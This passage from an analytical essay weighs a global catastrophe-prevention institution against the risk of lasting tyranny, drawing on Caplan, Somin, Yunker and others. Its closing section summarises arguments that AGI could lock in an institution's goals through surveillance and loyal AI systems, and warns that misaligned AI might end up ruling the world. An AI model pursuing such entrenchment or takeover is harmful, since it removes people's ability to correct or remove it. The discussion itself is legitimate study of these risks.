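A narrow institution could expand its powers over time even if its leaders had good motives. If it had to prevent catastrophe for centuries, it would also have to stay in power that long. Its leaders could sincerely regard a popular movement to abolish it as a threat to humanity and suppress the movement. They might also slow down harmless technologies that could strengthen their opponents, and develop dangerous weapons to stay ahead of everyone else. One reply is that well-designed rules would require leaders to weigh these harms, and that they might need such powers only during an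 unusually dangerous period. But someone would then have to be able to take the powers back when that period ended.

### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan develops the claim about rivals in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Summarizing the chapter on Econlib in 2005, he argued that totalitarian regimes have been terrible but fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat, while Soviet and Chinese rule became much milder after Stalin and Mao died.

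Caplan thinks the leaders' deaths mattered because their successors knew about the rest of the world. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders see how those countries work, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they see weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could prevent such doubts, and new technology might help it choose only loyal successors. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger.

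Caplan's theory is based on very few regimes. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice since 1948 despite having a much freer and richer country next door, so rivals do not always bring a regime down. But it has also fallen far behind South Korea, as the theory would predict, and it survives partly because it can threaten its neighbours.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will be used to justify one. His reasoning, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains, is that fascist and communist movements both claimed the world faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices could avert. An institution whose whole purpose is to prevent catastrophe could always point to such a danger.

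80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, thinks the risk is much lower than 5 per cent because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual. This only partly answers Caplan, whose figure includes a tyranny that collapses after a thousand years. 80,000 Hours also thinks some increases in global cooperation are probably worth the risk, but is unsure how to make the trade-off.

Somin argues more broadly that a world government would reduce useful competition between countries, worsen voter ignorance, and leave people who disliked its policies with nowhere else to go. His example is a proposed minimum tax on multinational companies, which a world government could impose everywhere. These objections apply mostly to governments with general powers. An institution limited to weapons, dangerous technologies and a few gases would leave tax policy to states, and people could still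 move from a badly governed country to a better one. His warning about despotism also applies to a narrow institution, because it concerns who controls the force.

### How small risks add up

Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that adds up to a 63 per cent chance. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that democracy survives.

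| Risk each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear war and to tyranny, so it does not favour either side. It shows that an institution designed to last a thousand years has to be far safer than one designed to last thirty. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but a young institution might be fragile. A long period without disaster would also be some evidence that the risk was low.

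How long a dictatorship lasts matters as much as how often one begins. If periods of free government last 100 years on average and dictatorships last 25, the world spends 20 per cent of its time under dictatorship. If dictatorships last 1,000 years instead, it spends 91 per cent. If Caplan is right about rivals, removing them would mainly make dictatorships last longer, even if they became no more frequent.

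### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Supporters of a strong institution reply that leaving states as they are is also dangerous. In *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015), the economist James Yunker notes that sceptics often think humanity is too irrational to create a world government. He argues that they must then explain why they expect humanity to be rational enough to avoid nuclear war forever. *Singleton*, an online essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, predicts that such a government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but warns that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be one.

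Let *c* be the probability of a catastrophe over some period, and *t* the probability of a lasting world tyranny. A 0 marks the probability without the institution and a 1 marks the probability with it. If *C* and *T* measure how bad the two outcomes are, the institution does more good than harm when

(c₀ − c₁) × C > (t₁ − t₀) × T.

Suppose the institution would cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 17 to 5 per cent, but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 1 to 10 per cent. Because it cuts the first risk by 12 percentage points and raises the second by 9, it is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if tyranny is more than a third worse. If they are equally bad, the risk of tyranny with the institution has to stay below 13 per cent over the century, or about 0.14 per cent a year. Somin's figure of 1 per cent a year is about seven times that, although many of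 the dictatorships he has in mind would not last.

Nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubted that the danger from small groups was growing, because he had seen no data showing such a trend. He also thought that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, so he might expect an institution to remove less risk than its supporters hope. The missing trend is weaker evidence, because a black ball would be a sudden break from the past.

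Tyranny is possible without a global institution, because one state might conquer the others, perhaps with the help of a lead in AI. An institution that prevents conquest lowers this risk, but it could also cause catastrophes of its own. The Taiping civil war in nineteenth-century China probably killed more than 20 million people, so replacing wars between states with rebellions against a world authority might not save many lives.

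The choice of threshold also matters, since people might recover from a disaster that only just met Bostrom's. In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar line for tyranny. He counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys most of humanity's chances of a good future, but not if those chances remain when it ends. A supporter should not treat recoverable disasters on one side of the inequality as being as bad as an irrecoverable tyranny on the other.

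A strong institution should also be compared with the best weaker arrangement rather than with no arrangement at all. Somin thinks that a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, and cites the Montreal Protocol. The protocol is less voluntary than he implies, since it uses trade restrictions to penalize countries that don't join. But if such an arrangement already cut the risk of catastrophe from 17 to 8 per cent, a strong institution would remove only 3 more points, and the 9 points it added to the risk of tyranny would far outweigh that benefit.

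### Restraint without a ruler

Most safeguards against tyranny would also make the institution worse at preventing catastrophe. Daniel Deudney, who distrusts a world state with a monopoly on weapons, wants to avoid a central ruler altogether. In a passage that Yunker quotes, Deudney proposes mutual restraints on nuclear weapons within governments as well as between them.

Deudney's historical model is the United States before its civil war, which he calls the Philadelphian system. The states had their own militias, the federal army was tiny, and each level of government could resist the other. This prevented central tyranny and, for more than seventy years, a major war between the states. The system ended when the states disagreed about slavery, which neither side would let the other decide. Mutual restraint can stop anyone from acting too hastily, but it cannot overrule a determined great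 power, so it cannot give a declining state the guarantee it would need.

### A federation that members can leave

Yunker proposes a world federation with weaker powers over its members. His Federal Union of Democratic Nations would have a directly elected legislature, a power to tax, and an armed force about the size of Britain's or France's, including nuclear weapons. But members could keep any weapons they liked, including nuclear ones, and could leave whenever they chose. Their national forces would wear the same uniform as the Union's, but a member in an irreparable dispute with the Union could use its own forces to protect its right to leave.

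Every law would need two majorities in the legislature, possibly of 60 per cent each. One would weight each representative's vote by the district's population, the other by the revenue the district provides. If rich countries had 20 per cent of the population but provided 70 per cent of the revenue, neither they nor the poor countries could pass a law alone. This would prevent drastic redistribution, but it would also let either group block a limit on emissions.

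These limits would make tyranny much less likely. But a state that wanted to start a war, build a forbidden weapon or run a reckless AI project could leave. Yunker accepts that the federation would be less effective in the short run, and expects disarmament to follow only after many decades of growing trust. He says a few absent countries would do little harm, and notes that nobody blamed the United Nations' failures on Switzerland's absence before it joined in 2002. But Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, and a ban would be damaged much more if the United States or Russia left it.

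The federation is also broader than a minimal institution. It would explore space, take over bodies such as the Universal Postal Union, and run a huge investment programme in poor countries. Yunker limits the force it could use but not the policy areas it could act in. A minimal institution would need more force, but in fewer areas.

### Dividing control of the force

A middle course is to create a strong force but divide its command. In another passage that Yunker quotes, the political theorist Luis Cabrera suggests that each region could keep forces able to respond to violence, while a global body would have its own forces for crises or for opposing an aggressive region.

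Suppose there are five regional commands, and the institution can act only if at least three agree. Each has a 10 per cent chance of joining an attempt to seize power, and a 30 per cent chance of refusing a legitimate order in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, an attempted seizure would get the three commands it needs less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if a single command had control. The institution would fail to act in an emergency 16 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent. Dividing control therefore seems to reduce both risks.

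Requiring all five commands to agree would cut the chance of a seizure to one in 100,000, but the institution would then fail to act in 83 per cent of emergencies. The calculation also depends heavily on the commands deciding independently. Several might adopt the same popular ideology, or refuse to attack the same great power because they feared its nuclear weapons. Divided control therefore protects better against a few ambitious generals than against a movement with supporters everywhere.

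### Leaving the institution but not the ban

A right to leave would protect states from a tyrannical institution, but an unlimited right would defeat a ban on weapons. The treaty could instead let a state withdraw from the institution's budget, elections and aid programmes, while still requiring it to accept inspections and do without the banned technology. Members could then protest against expansion by cutting off money and support, but this would not protect them from abuse by the inspectors or the institution's force.

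Somin also values people's ability to "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country, which requires having somewhere else to go. He concedes that a world government might make migration easier. If an institution had no control over most of national life, people could still escape most bad policies by moving, but not the worldwide surveillance that "easy nukes" might require.

### When AI keeps the rules

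Institutions change partly because people run them. Officials retire, soldiers refuse orders, and new leaders want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these sources of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The argument has three parts, and the first is that an institution could preserve its goals exactly. Written rules are ambiguous, so it could store whole AI minds to interpret them in new cases. Digital error correction would keep the stored minds accurate, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from accidents.

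AI systems could carry out the institution's goals in place of people who might have other aims. Experience might gradually change the systems' values, so the institution could test them often, reset them, or ask a fresh copy about important decisions. It could also take a majority vote among systems with different experiences. If three systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, but voting would not help if they all shared the same flaw.

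An institution that already dominated the world could prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It could outnumber its opponents with loyal AI systems and watch people closely enough to stop them from building a rival. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, Finnveden and his co-authors think it could pursue its goals for millions of years.

They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. It depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Without a solution, they think AI systems with the wrong goals might end up ruling the world instead. Becoming dominant would be another large step. Ord also points out that technology gives rebels new tools as well as governments, such as encrypted messages, but he sees a credible chance that the balance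 will shift towards control.

The philosopher William MacAskill's later paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, summarized in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among several developments that could shape the very long-term future. MacAskill considers it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident that these events will occur.

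*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could let an institution preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. If that is right, AI could make a narrow mandate much more secure. AI inspectors need not seek promotion, a larger budget or a wider mandate, so the political part of Haas's spillover might largely disappear. The practical part would remain, because a new technology could still make the old limits useless.

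But the same methods would preserve a bad rule just as well. A mandate fixed in 1930, for example, might still be focused on battleships. Finnveden et al. note that an institution trying to keep its values from changing could, at the extreme, stop philosophical reflection and technological progress. Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so such an institution could cause one of the disasters it was created to prevent.

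*AGI and Lock-in* also describes institutions that could be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. For example, AI systems could keep an institution for preventing catastrophe to its mandate unless three-quarters of the member states voted to change the mandate or shut the institution down. Members could then correct mistakes, and no official could expand the mandate alone. But whoever gained control of three-quarters of the governments would also control an institution that nobody else could stop.
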